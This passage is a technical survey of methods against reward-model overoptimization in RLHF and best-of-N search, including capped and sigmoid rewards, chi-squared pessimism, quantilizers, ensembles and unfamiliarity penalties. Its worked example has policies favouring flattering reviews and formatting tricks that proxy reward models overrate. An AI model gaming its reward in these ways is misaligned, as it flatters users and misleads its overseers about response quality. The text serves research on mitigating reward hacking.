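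If the reference is too low, the reward saturates before the responses are good, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. For helpfulness, the researchers used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 samples. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". Using a fixed reference of 0 for every prompt made training worse than leaving the scores untransformed.

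They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, using reward models with 220 million parameters and many strengths of the KL penalty. At every KL divergence, the log-sigmoid reward led to higher win rates than the raw score, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. The judge is a useful second check because the larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the small ones and could share some of their errors. With the log-sigmoid reward, the policy also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer, two tricks that the small reward models scored highly.

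The log-sigmoid can also change the outcome of best-of-N when the score combines several rewards. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the sum of the log-sigmoids is higher for the first response. If the two judgments are independent, that sum is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good on both counts, which is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. In tests with up to 191 samples, best-of-N with the transformed sum more often returned a response that was better than the starting model's median on both.

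The weaker result in the PAR comparison doesn't necessarily contradict this. Fu and colleagues used a different model and a single, weak KL penalty. Their log-sigmoid policy still did far better than the one trained on the unchanged score.

### A target beyond which more reward counts for nothing

A sigmoid leaves a small advantage to the higher of two very high scores. A target removes it completely, by treating every score above the target as equal. In the business-plan example, suppose the software caps the proxy reward at 0.9 and breaks ties at random. Excellent and flattering reviews then tie at 0.9, and the base model writes nine excellent reviews for every flattering one. Best-of-N returns an ordinary review with probability 0.90^N, worth 0.5, and otherwise a random review from the tied group, worth 0.9 on average:

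mean true reward = 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.90^N

| Cap on the proxy | Best-of-17 | Best-of-256 | Tilting, β = 0.1 | Tilting, β = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

With a cap of 0.9, the true reward tends to 0.9 rather than 0 as the software draws more samples. The cap also limits how far the search can move from the base model. One review in ten reaches the cap, so the KL divergence can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, however many samples the software draws. With a cap of 0.5, every review gets the same score, so the user gets a random draw from the base model.

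The cap stops the reward model from affecting the choice among reviews that score above the target, so those reviews keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the base model. This is close to one of the cautious methods, choosing at random from a top share of the responses. The cap helps only if most of the responses above the target are actually good.

### Targets for the average reward

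Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues used targets in training before most of the work on squashing. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), they trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured word overlap with what the person had said, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic measures stood in for the true reward. As either reward rose, this average rose and then fell, and they called the turning point the proxy point. The best combination of the two rewards differed from their individual proxy points because the rewards are correlated.

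They then trained the policy to stay as close as possible to the base model while both rewards reached their proxy points. During training, the weight on each reward rises while the reward is below its target and falls, below zero if necessary, when the reward is above it. This did better than PPO with fixed weights and remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% lower gave faster early progress but a lower plateau, and targets 10% higher also gave worse results.

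These targets apply to the *average* reward. They protect less than a cap on each response, because a policy can meet them by mixing overrated responses with dull ones. In the business-plan example, no target for the average proxy reward gets the mean true reward above about 0.74, whereas a cap of 0.9 on each review allows 0.90. With a single reward, the policy closest to the base model with a given average score is a tilted policy, so choosing the target is another way to choose β. The method of Moskovitz and colleagues is more useful with several rewards, since it also finds the weights between them.

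*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reuses the method with one learned reward model. It finds the turning point by comparing training runs with a gold model, repeats this several times and keeps the most conservative target. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a target to each response as the model writes it. For harmlessness scores between −36 and 0, the paper argues that responses above about −12 already satisfy people, so the score need not go higher. It suggests using GPT-4's judgments to choose the threshold and human feedback to refine it.

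### The best reward within a fixed range

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses what shape a reward should have if it must lie between 0 and B. For a policy that tilts by the reward it receives, the best design gives B to every response above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the mean true reward of the resulting policy. Raising one response's reward makes that response more likely and all the others proportionally less likely. This increases the mean true reward exactly when the response's own true reward is above the current mean, so those responses should get B and the rest should get 0.

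The theorem assumes that the designer knows the true reward. In practice the designer has only the proxy, and the business-plan example shows that the same rule can then work well or fail depending on how hard the policy searches. With B/β = 5, the threshold calculated from proxy scores is 0.89, so excellent and flattering reviews both receive B. The mean true reward is 0.88, higher than ordinary tilting achieves at any β. With B/β = 10, the threshold rises to nearly 1.0, only flattering reviews receive B, and the mean true reward falls to almost zero.

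Because a hard threshold is so sensitive, the researchers used a steep sigmoid centred on it in their experiments. They estimated the threshold from 10 samples per prompt and steered two 8-billion-parameter models as they wrote. The method had the highest average reward in every setting. The guiding reward model also measured that average, which makes it weak evidence, but GPT-4 rated the responses at least as good as those of the unshaped method in about 67% of comparisons. (That figure counts ties as successes.)

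### What a ceiling can't fix

The most serious objection to bounding the reward is that a bad response can still rank first. A sigmoid and a win rate both keep the reward model's order, so a hard enough search still finds the flattering response. Bounding does limit the size of an error, which helps when errors are rare and enormous or when large rewards destabilize training. It helps little with a moderate error on a fairly common kind of response. Capping the reward at a target can help in that case, but only by making the bad response tie with good ones.

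Saturation also hides real differences between good responses. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested a plain cap with controlled decoding, which reweights each token by its predicted value. On one dataset, the average reward was 2.95 without steering, 3.10 with the unchanged score and 2.96 with the cap, so the cap removed nearly all the benefit. With another steering method, the same cap was slightly better than the unchanged score (3.29 against 3.26). A gradual ceiling loses less information than a hard one, and less is lost under either if the reward model's distinctions at the top are mostly noise, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues suspect. Saturation is still a problem when those differences are real and matter to the user, such as the difference between a proof with a small gap and a complete one.

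Finally, nobody knows the right cap in advance. In the business-plan example, any cap above 0.5 and up to 0.9 gives the same good result with best-of-N, but a cap of 0.91 breaks the tie in favour of the flattering reviews, and with enough samples the true reward again falls to zero. Moskovitz and colleagues had to query their substitute for the true reward to find their targets, and their version that adjusts the targets during a single training run needs such queries too. Alternatives that avoid the queries, such as the 85th percentile of the base model's scores, show how a score ranks among other responses but not whether the responses above it are good.

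Setting the cap too high is worse than setting it too low, at least in a hard search. A cap that is too low loses some improvement and at worst returns the base model's quality, 0.54 in the example, while one that is too high can reduce quality to 0. This is a reason to err on the low side, and to have people read a sample of the responses that reach the cap before relying on it.

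## Ways of searching cautiously

A cap on the reward works only if the developer sets it no higher than the scores of good responses. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to restrain a search, and much of the theory starts with the question of how badly best-of-N can fail.

### Two jobs for one number

Huang and colleagues proved that the regret of best-of-N, the amount by which its mean true reward falls short of a better policy's, is at most a constant times:

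R × coverage × log(R/ε) / N + √(N × squared error)

Here R is the maximum reward and ε is the square root of the average squared error. The first term covers the risk that N samples don't include a good enough response, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers the reward model's mistakes. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as the base model does, so the reward model's average squared error on the responses it returns is at most N times the average on the base model's responses. Taking the square root gives a limit on the typical error.

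Suppose R is 1, the coverage coefficient is 10 and the squared error is 0.0001 (a typical error of 0.01). If we ignore the constant and the logarithm, the two terms are 1 and 0.03 with 10 samples, 0.1 and 0.1 with 100, and 0.001 and 1 with 10,000. Their sum is smallest, about 0.19, with roughly 160 samples, and the guarantee is worthless with 10,000.

N sets how much computation the search uses, and it is also the only limit on how far the search can favour responses that the reward model overrates. A developer with enough compute for 10,000 samples per prompt therefore has to leave most of it unused. The right N depends on the coverage and the reward model's error, which are usually unknown and differ between prompts.

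Tuning N perfectly doesn't fully solve this. In the worst case, best-of-N's regret shrinks only like ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's typical error, while the lower limit on any method's regret shrinks like ε. Making ε 1,000 times smaller would therefore improve best-of-N's guarantee by a factor of 100 and the best possible guarantee by a factor of 1,000. But when *uniform* coverage is good, meaning the better policy makes no response much more likely than the base model does, a well-chosen N comes close to the limit.

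### Penalizing concentration

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, has a separate setting for caution. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which is half of the coverage coefficient minus one:

objective = average proxy reward − β × ½ × (coverage of the policy − 1)

A short calculation justifies this penalty. A policy's average error is the base model's average of (probability ratio × error). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that is at most √(average squared ratio × average squared error), and the average squared ratio is the policy's coverage coefficient. Penalizing the coefficient therefore penalizes the largest overestimate the policy could exploit, even if no one knows which responses the reward model overrates.

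The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each base probability by max(0, (score − λ)/β), where λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tilting multiplies by an exponential of the score, whereas this weight grows only in a straight line. To sample from the policy, the software takes these steps:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) over these responses equals β. This only requires sorting the scores.
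3. Go through a second batch of N responses. Accept each with probability (score − λ)/(R − λ), or never if its score is below λ, and return the first one accepted.
4. If the whole batch fails, return one more draw from the base model.

In the business-plan example with β = 0.04, the threshold λ is 0.51. The software never accepts an ordinary review, accepts an excellent one 80% of the time, and always accepts a flattering one. Since excellent reviews are nine times as common as flattering ones, 88% of the returned reviews are excellent and 12% flattering, for a mean true reward of 0.88. The search takes about 12 draws on average. Allowing a million draws makes no difference, because the search stops at the first acceptance.

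The results still depend heavily on β. With β = 0.1, more than half of the returned reviews are ordinary and the mean true reward is 0.68. With β = 0.001, every returned review is flattering and the mean true reward is 0. The theory gives a recommended β of about √(squared error/coverage). For a policy that writes only excellent reviews, this is 0.03, which would give a true reward of 0.87. But this calculation uses the true rewards, which a developer wouldn't have.

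### What the guarantee promises

For any β, and given enough samples, the regret of InferenceTimePessimism is at most a constant times:

√(coverage × squared error) + β × coverage + squared error/β

The second term is the regret from too much caution, and the third is the regret from too little. With the recommended β, all three terms are equal, and their total matches the lowest regret any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor. This bound no longer depends on N, so extra samples can't push the regret above it. Huang and colleagues call the method scaling-monotonic, which slightly overstates the guarantee, because more samples can still increase the regret if it starts below the bound.

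Sampling requires roughly R/β samples, times a logarithm. Sampling from the *tilted* policy in the same way could take about e^(R/β) samples, because its probability ratios can be much larger. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 samples instead of 10, ignoring the logarithm. In some cases, no value of β lets a KL penalty achieve the best guarantee.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* applies the same idea in training. Its method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes DPO only by replacing the logarithm of each probability ratio with the logarithm plus the ratio itself. With β = 0.1, raising a response's implied reward by 1 requires making the response about 22,000 times more likely under DPO, but only about 9 times more likely under the new loss. The policy can therefore fit the same preferences while changing much less.

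### How it did in experiments

Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses to each prompt from several small language models and scored them with four reward models. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and multiple-choice questions. The table gives four of the twelve results for Phi-3-Mini, as percentage changes in accuracy from a single sample:

| Task and reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
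| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GSM8K, ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| MATH, ArmoRM (7 billion) | +21.7 | +26.7 |
| MATH, Llama-RM (3 billion) | +41.7 | +41.5 |

The cautious method clearly helped with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N did worse than no search. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favors the cautious method because it used the best β for each case while best-of-N always used all 8,192 samples, although a developer who could tune β could presumably have tuned N too.

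The researchers suspect that the method's advantage doesn't show on questions graded only as right or wrong. If the better policy chooses evenly among correct answers, every probability ratio is the same, uniform and average coverage are equal, and a tuned best-of-N should be nearly optimal. Grading whole proofs might show a larger difference, but they left testing that for later work.

A safety filter that screens the responses first can let some unsafe ones through. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that a bounded chi-squared divergence also limits how far the search can favour these unsafe responses, but can't remove them.

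### Choosing at random from the top scores

Sriraman and Block, who measure win rates instead of mean reward and pairwise disagreements instead of squared error, reached a more favourable verdict on best-of-N. On their measures, its regret is at most a constant times:

N × disagreement × log(1/disagreement) + excess

The excess is the part of the better policy's probability above roughly N times the base model's (the exact multiplier is N divided by the same logarithm). They also proved that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from the logarithm, so a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal.

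The first term still grows with N, so performance still declines when best-of-N is badly tuned. The proposed remedy is to draw N responses, keep the top 1/M by score, and return one of those at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, the method returns one of the 100 highest-scoring responses. However large N is, no response is more than about M times as likely as under the base model, so the regret is at most a constant times M × disagreement + excess + 1/N. Increasing N only makes the estimate of the cutoff more precise.

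Picking at random from the top-scoring tenth of responses has a proxy win rate of 95% against the base model, the same as best-of-19. But the very highest-scoring responses are the most likely to be overrated, and best-of-19 makes them 19 times as likely as they are under the base model, compared with 10 times for picking from the top tenth.

*Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) had proposed the same rule for AI systems in general, as a safer alternative to maximizing an objective that might be wrong. A quantilizer ranks the actions a trusted source, such as a person, might take, and chooses at random from the top 1/M of them. Even if the objective completely misjudges how harmful actions are, the average harm is at most M times what it would have been under the trusted source.

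In the business-plan example, M = 10 has the same effect as a cap of 0.9 on the proxy reward, because the excellent and flattering reviews together make up the top tenth. The mean true reward is 0.9 with M = 10, 0.8 with M = 20, 0.5 with M = 50, and 0 with M = 100, where the top hundredth is all flattery. The rule removes the danger of drawing too many samples, but the developer still has to know roughly how common the overrated responses are.

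The guarantee is weaker if the opponent is another model, as on benchmarks that compare responses with GPT-4's. The first two terms then grow with the largest ratio between the opponent's probabilities and the base model's, and the 1/N becomes √(M/N).

### What the disagreement is about

The two papers, both co-written by Adam Block, use different standards for a good result but don't contradict each other. In both, best-of-N eventually declines, and a developer who wants to avoid this needs a second setting.

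A win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse a response is. Suppose a method's responses are 0.01 better than the opponent's 99.9% of the time and 100 worse the rest of the time. It wins 99.9% of comparisons, but its mean true reward is about 0.09 lower. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N is suboptimal in cases that depend on rare responses with large differences in reward. As Sriraman and Block point out, such responses hardly affect a win rate.

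For someone choosing between two drafts of a letter, the win rate seems the better measure, because a difference of 0.3 in a letter's quality has no clear meaning. For medical advice or commands that an agent will run, rare disasters matter more than frequent small improvements, so the mean is the better guide if someone can put numbers on the outcomes. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures agree.

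Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than top-quantile selection when measured by win rate. Their paper has no experiments, though, and they expect developers to keep using plain best-of-N unless they need protection against large N.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/β). A tiny β gives ordinary best-of-N, and a huge one gives a random draw from the base model. As N grows, the result approaches the tilted policy with the same β.

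If a batch of 100 business-plan reviews matches the base model's proportions, it contains one flattering review, and best-of-100 would return it. Soft best-of-N with β = 0.1 would return it only 20% of the time, which is also how often the tilted policy produces a flattering review.

If scores lie between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues show that the method's KL divergence from the base model is at most:

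log( N / (1 + (N − 1) × e^(−R/β)) )

With R = 1 and β = 0.5, this is 1.9 nats for 64 samples and never exceeds 2, however many are drawn. They also derive an upper limit on regret and show that, when the reward model makes mistakes, some β can give soft best-of-N a lower limit than ordinary best-of-N, though this doesn't show that its actual regret is lower. When the reward model is perfect, softening only lowers the reward.

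A test of softening used a 1-billion-parameter model, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and a language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening reduced the decline.

The table compares the rules in the business-plan example with unlimited samples. It shows each rule at one well-chosen setting and one that is too greedy.

| Rule | Well-chosen setting | True reward | Greedy setting | True reward |
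| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft best-of-N | β = 0.1 | 0.73 | β = 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Chi-squared penalty | β = 0.04 | 0.88 | β = 0.001 | 0.00 |
| Top-quantile selection | M = 10 | 0.90 | M = 100 | 0.00 |

Soft best-of-N does worst because its exponential weighting favours the flattering reviews more strongly for their slightly higher scores. The methods could rank differently with another reward model. If the best responses scored highest, exponential weighting would be an advantage.

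### Finding the peak with true rewards

HedgeTune, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, chooses the setting by looking for the peak directly. It needs a set of responses for which the developer knows both the proxy score and the true reward. From these it estimates T(u), the true reward at each score quantile. For best-of-N, it then solves for the N at which:

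average of T(u) × (1/N + log u) over the winner's quantile = 0

The left-hand side is the slope of the mean true reward as N changes. The factor 1/N + log u is positive for roughly the top 1/N of responses and negative for the rest, so the slope is positive as long as the top responses have higher true reward, on average, than the lower-ranked ones they displace. In the business-plan example, the solution is N = 17.4, which fits the peak at 17 samples. The same approach can set β for soft best-of-N.

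This is the most direct answer to the tuning problem, but it assumes that the developer can measure true reward. A program can measure it for mathematics, and a company could pay people to judge a few thousand responses, but that sample would reveal very little about the top ten-thousandth of the score range. The curve may also be different for new prompts. True reward can have more than one peak, so the solution may be only the first.

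### Adjusting the caution to each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to set the caution for each prompt from the proxy scores alone. Their method switches gradually between the exponential weights of soft best-of-N and straight-line weights like those of the chi-squared penalty:

weight = (1 + (α − 1) × score/β)^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, this becomes exp(score/β). At α = 2 it is a straight line.

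To choose α, the software scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and takes the K highest, where K is about √N. It calculates how far each of these scores, and the score ranked K + 1, is from 1. It then divides the distance for the score ranked K + 1 by the distance for each of the top K scores, and takes the logarithm of each ratio. The average of these logarithms, κ, is an estimate of how crowded the top of the range is. The software sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant.

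For example, if the five highest of 16 scores are 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.82 and 0.80, then κ is 0.40. With κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.8, which is fairly cautious. If the five highest scores are instead 0.30, 0.28, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25, then κ is 0.04 and α is 1.27, which is much closer to soft best-of-N. The argument is that a cautious search would miss the few good responses when high scores are rare. It is also that, when high scores are common, searching more aggressively gains little and exposes the search to the reward model's errors.

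Hsu and colleagues call a crowded top a "heavy tail", a term that usually refers to rare but enormous values. With up to 1,024 samples on mathematics, multiple-choice and instruction-following tasks, their method generally reached a higher true reward than the chi-squared method and avoided best-of-N's decline.

The comparison may understate what the chi-squared penalty can do. *Best-of-Tails* gives the weight at α = 2 as 1 + score/β, without the threshold λ that Huang and colleagues subtract. Without λ, no setting of β can exclude the ordinary business-plan reviews. Even with β close to zero, 83% of the returned reviews would be ordinary and the mean true reward would be 0.57, compared with 0.88 with the threshold. If the experiments used this form, it would partly explain why the pessimistic method stopped improving so early.

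Whatever the formula, the spacing of the proxy scores can't show whether the highest-scoring responses deserve their scores. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimate is noisy below about 50 samples, that scores that form several clusters can distort it, and that κ₀ and K need tuning.

### Penalties for unfamiliar responses

The methods so far make the search follow the reward model's ranking less closely, but they don't change the ranking. The search therefore always favours the flattering reviews at least as much as the excellent ones, relative to the base model. A penalty on individual responses can change the ranking.

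Suppose a measure of unfamiliarity is 0 for ordinary reviews, 1 for excellent ones and 3 for flattering ones, and the software subtracts w times this measure from the score. The adjusted scores are 0.5, 0.9 − w and 1.0 − 3w. If w is between 0.05 and 0.4, the excellent reviews rank first, and best-of-N approaches a true reward of 1 as N grows. If w is above 0.4, the ordinary reviews rank first. But if the measure is no higher for flattering reviews than for excellent ones, no value of w ranks the excellent ones first.

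*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) builds such a measure by reversing a technique from reinforcement learning. The original technique gives a system a bonus for visiting situations that a small network predicts badly, because bad predictions suggest that the situation is new. The reversed method, called "caution", trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses from the language model. It then subtracts a multiple of the network's squared prediction error from the reward model's score for each new response. Training requires prompts but no human labels, and the penalty takes about as much extra computation per response as the scoring itself.

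They trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems and tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
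| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K the combination did best and removed most of the decline. In the other two columns, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar-looking response, which is more puzzling. That result reflects how poorly OASST scored responses on those tasks at least as much as it reflects the penalty. A developer therefore needs some idea of how far to trust the reward model before choosing w.

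Responses may have counted as familiar partly because they followed the required format. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer that also left out the required marker before the final number. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another, a short, correct answer with the marker rose from 976th place to first. The penalty improved the rankings in both examples, but a program that checked for the marker could have made some of that improvement with less computation.

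When the network predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation, the best accuracy at N = 512 dropped from 81.0% to 74.9%. Larger predictors fitted the training responses more closely but led to slightly lower accuracy, probably because they could also predict the representations of strange responses.

The method gives up some good but unusual responses. Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared method too conservative because it restrains the search equally for all rare responses, even those the reward model is likely to score correctly. Their own penalty is more selective, but it can still count against good original answers, which can be as hard to predict as deceptive ones. Their proof that caution improves on best-of-N covers only a simplified setting with linear rewards, and it relies on assumptions they call somewhat strong.

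### Several reward models at once

Disagreement between reward models is another sign that a score is unreliable. A developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting points, and use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If three reward models score a flattering review 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4 and an excellent one 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the lowest scores are 0.4 and 0.8, so the excellent review ranks higher.

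Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a larger "gold" reward model as the true reward. With best-of-N, the rules practically eliminated the decline in gold reward. With PPO, they reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

The benefit of using the lowest score from several reward models depends on the models making different mistakes. If each of five models independently overrates flattery with probability 0.3, all five will overrate it only 0.24% of the time. But if they all learned to overrate it from the same annotators, even the lowest score will be too high. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found such shared errors. Ensembles worked better when the underlying language models had been pretrained separately, but even those ensembles didn't prevent some forms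 of reward hacking, because all their members shared the same weakness. These results fit the evidence that reward models inherit tendencies from the language models they are built on.

Taking the lowest score can also underrate good responses when the reward models' mistakes are independent. If each of five models underrates an excellent review with probability 0.2, the lowest score will be too low 67% of the time.

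Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how much this kind of pessimism can hurt training. When they trained a policy to maximize its reward under the worst plausible version of a single reward model, its gold reward peaked at 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. Their own method, which minimizes worst-case *regret*, reached 1.43. Regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same version of the reward.

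An example with two responses shows the difference. Suppose their scores are 1.0 and 0.9, and the true rewards may differ from these by 0.5 in total. A policy's reward is lowest if the response it favours is overrated by the full 0.5. A policy that maximizes its worst-case reward therefore chooses each response half the time, ignoring the scores. A policy that minimizes its worst-case regret chooses the higher-scoring response with probability 0.6, and this probability rises as the allowed error shrinks. Minimizing regret still requires a guess at the size of the error, but overestimating it does less harm.

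### Retraining the reward model on new responses

All these methods work around the reward model's mistakes. New comparisons can correct those mistakes, and searching makes the relevant comparisons much easier to collect. If annotators compare pairs of business-plan reviews from the base model, only about one pair in 556 contains both an excellent review and a flattering one. Tilting with β = 0.1 raises that share to 27%. Annotators who recognise the error in the plan's costs would then quickly teach the reward model to rank the excellent reviews first.

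This requires new human judgments in every round, and the policy may find the reward model's next mistake before they arrive, so the search still needs limits between rounds. Retraining a large reward model after every policy update would also take too much computation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that takes less computation, called R2M. It also gives the reward model the policy's internal representation of each response. After each policy update, R2M retrains only the layers that combine this input with the reward model's representation and produce the score.

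Adding R2M to RLOO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points, or by 2.9 to 6.1 points after adjusting for response length. On summaries of Reddit posts, the gain was 6.3 points.

R2M uses no new human comparisons. For each prompt, it labels the response with the highest current score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. It also trains the reward model to spread its scores further apart within each group. This may help the reward model keep distinguishing between responses as the policy changes. But if the reward model already ranks flattery first, R2M will label the flattering review as preferred and reinforce the error.

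With human labels, the main risk is that retraining a reward model only on the latest responses can make it worse at recognising failures that the policy has stopped making. Cieślak and Łubiński found this problem with learned checkers. Mixing in older comparisons, as *DeepSeekMath* did, is an easy precaution.
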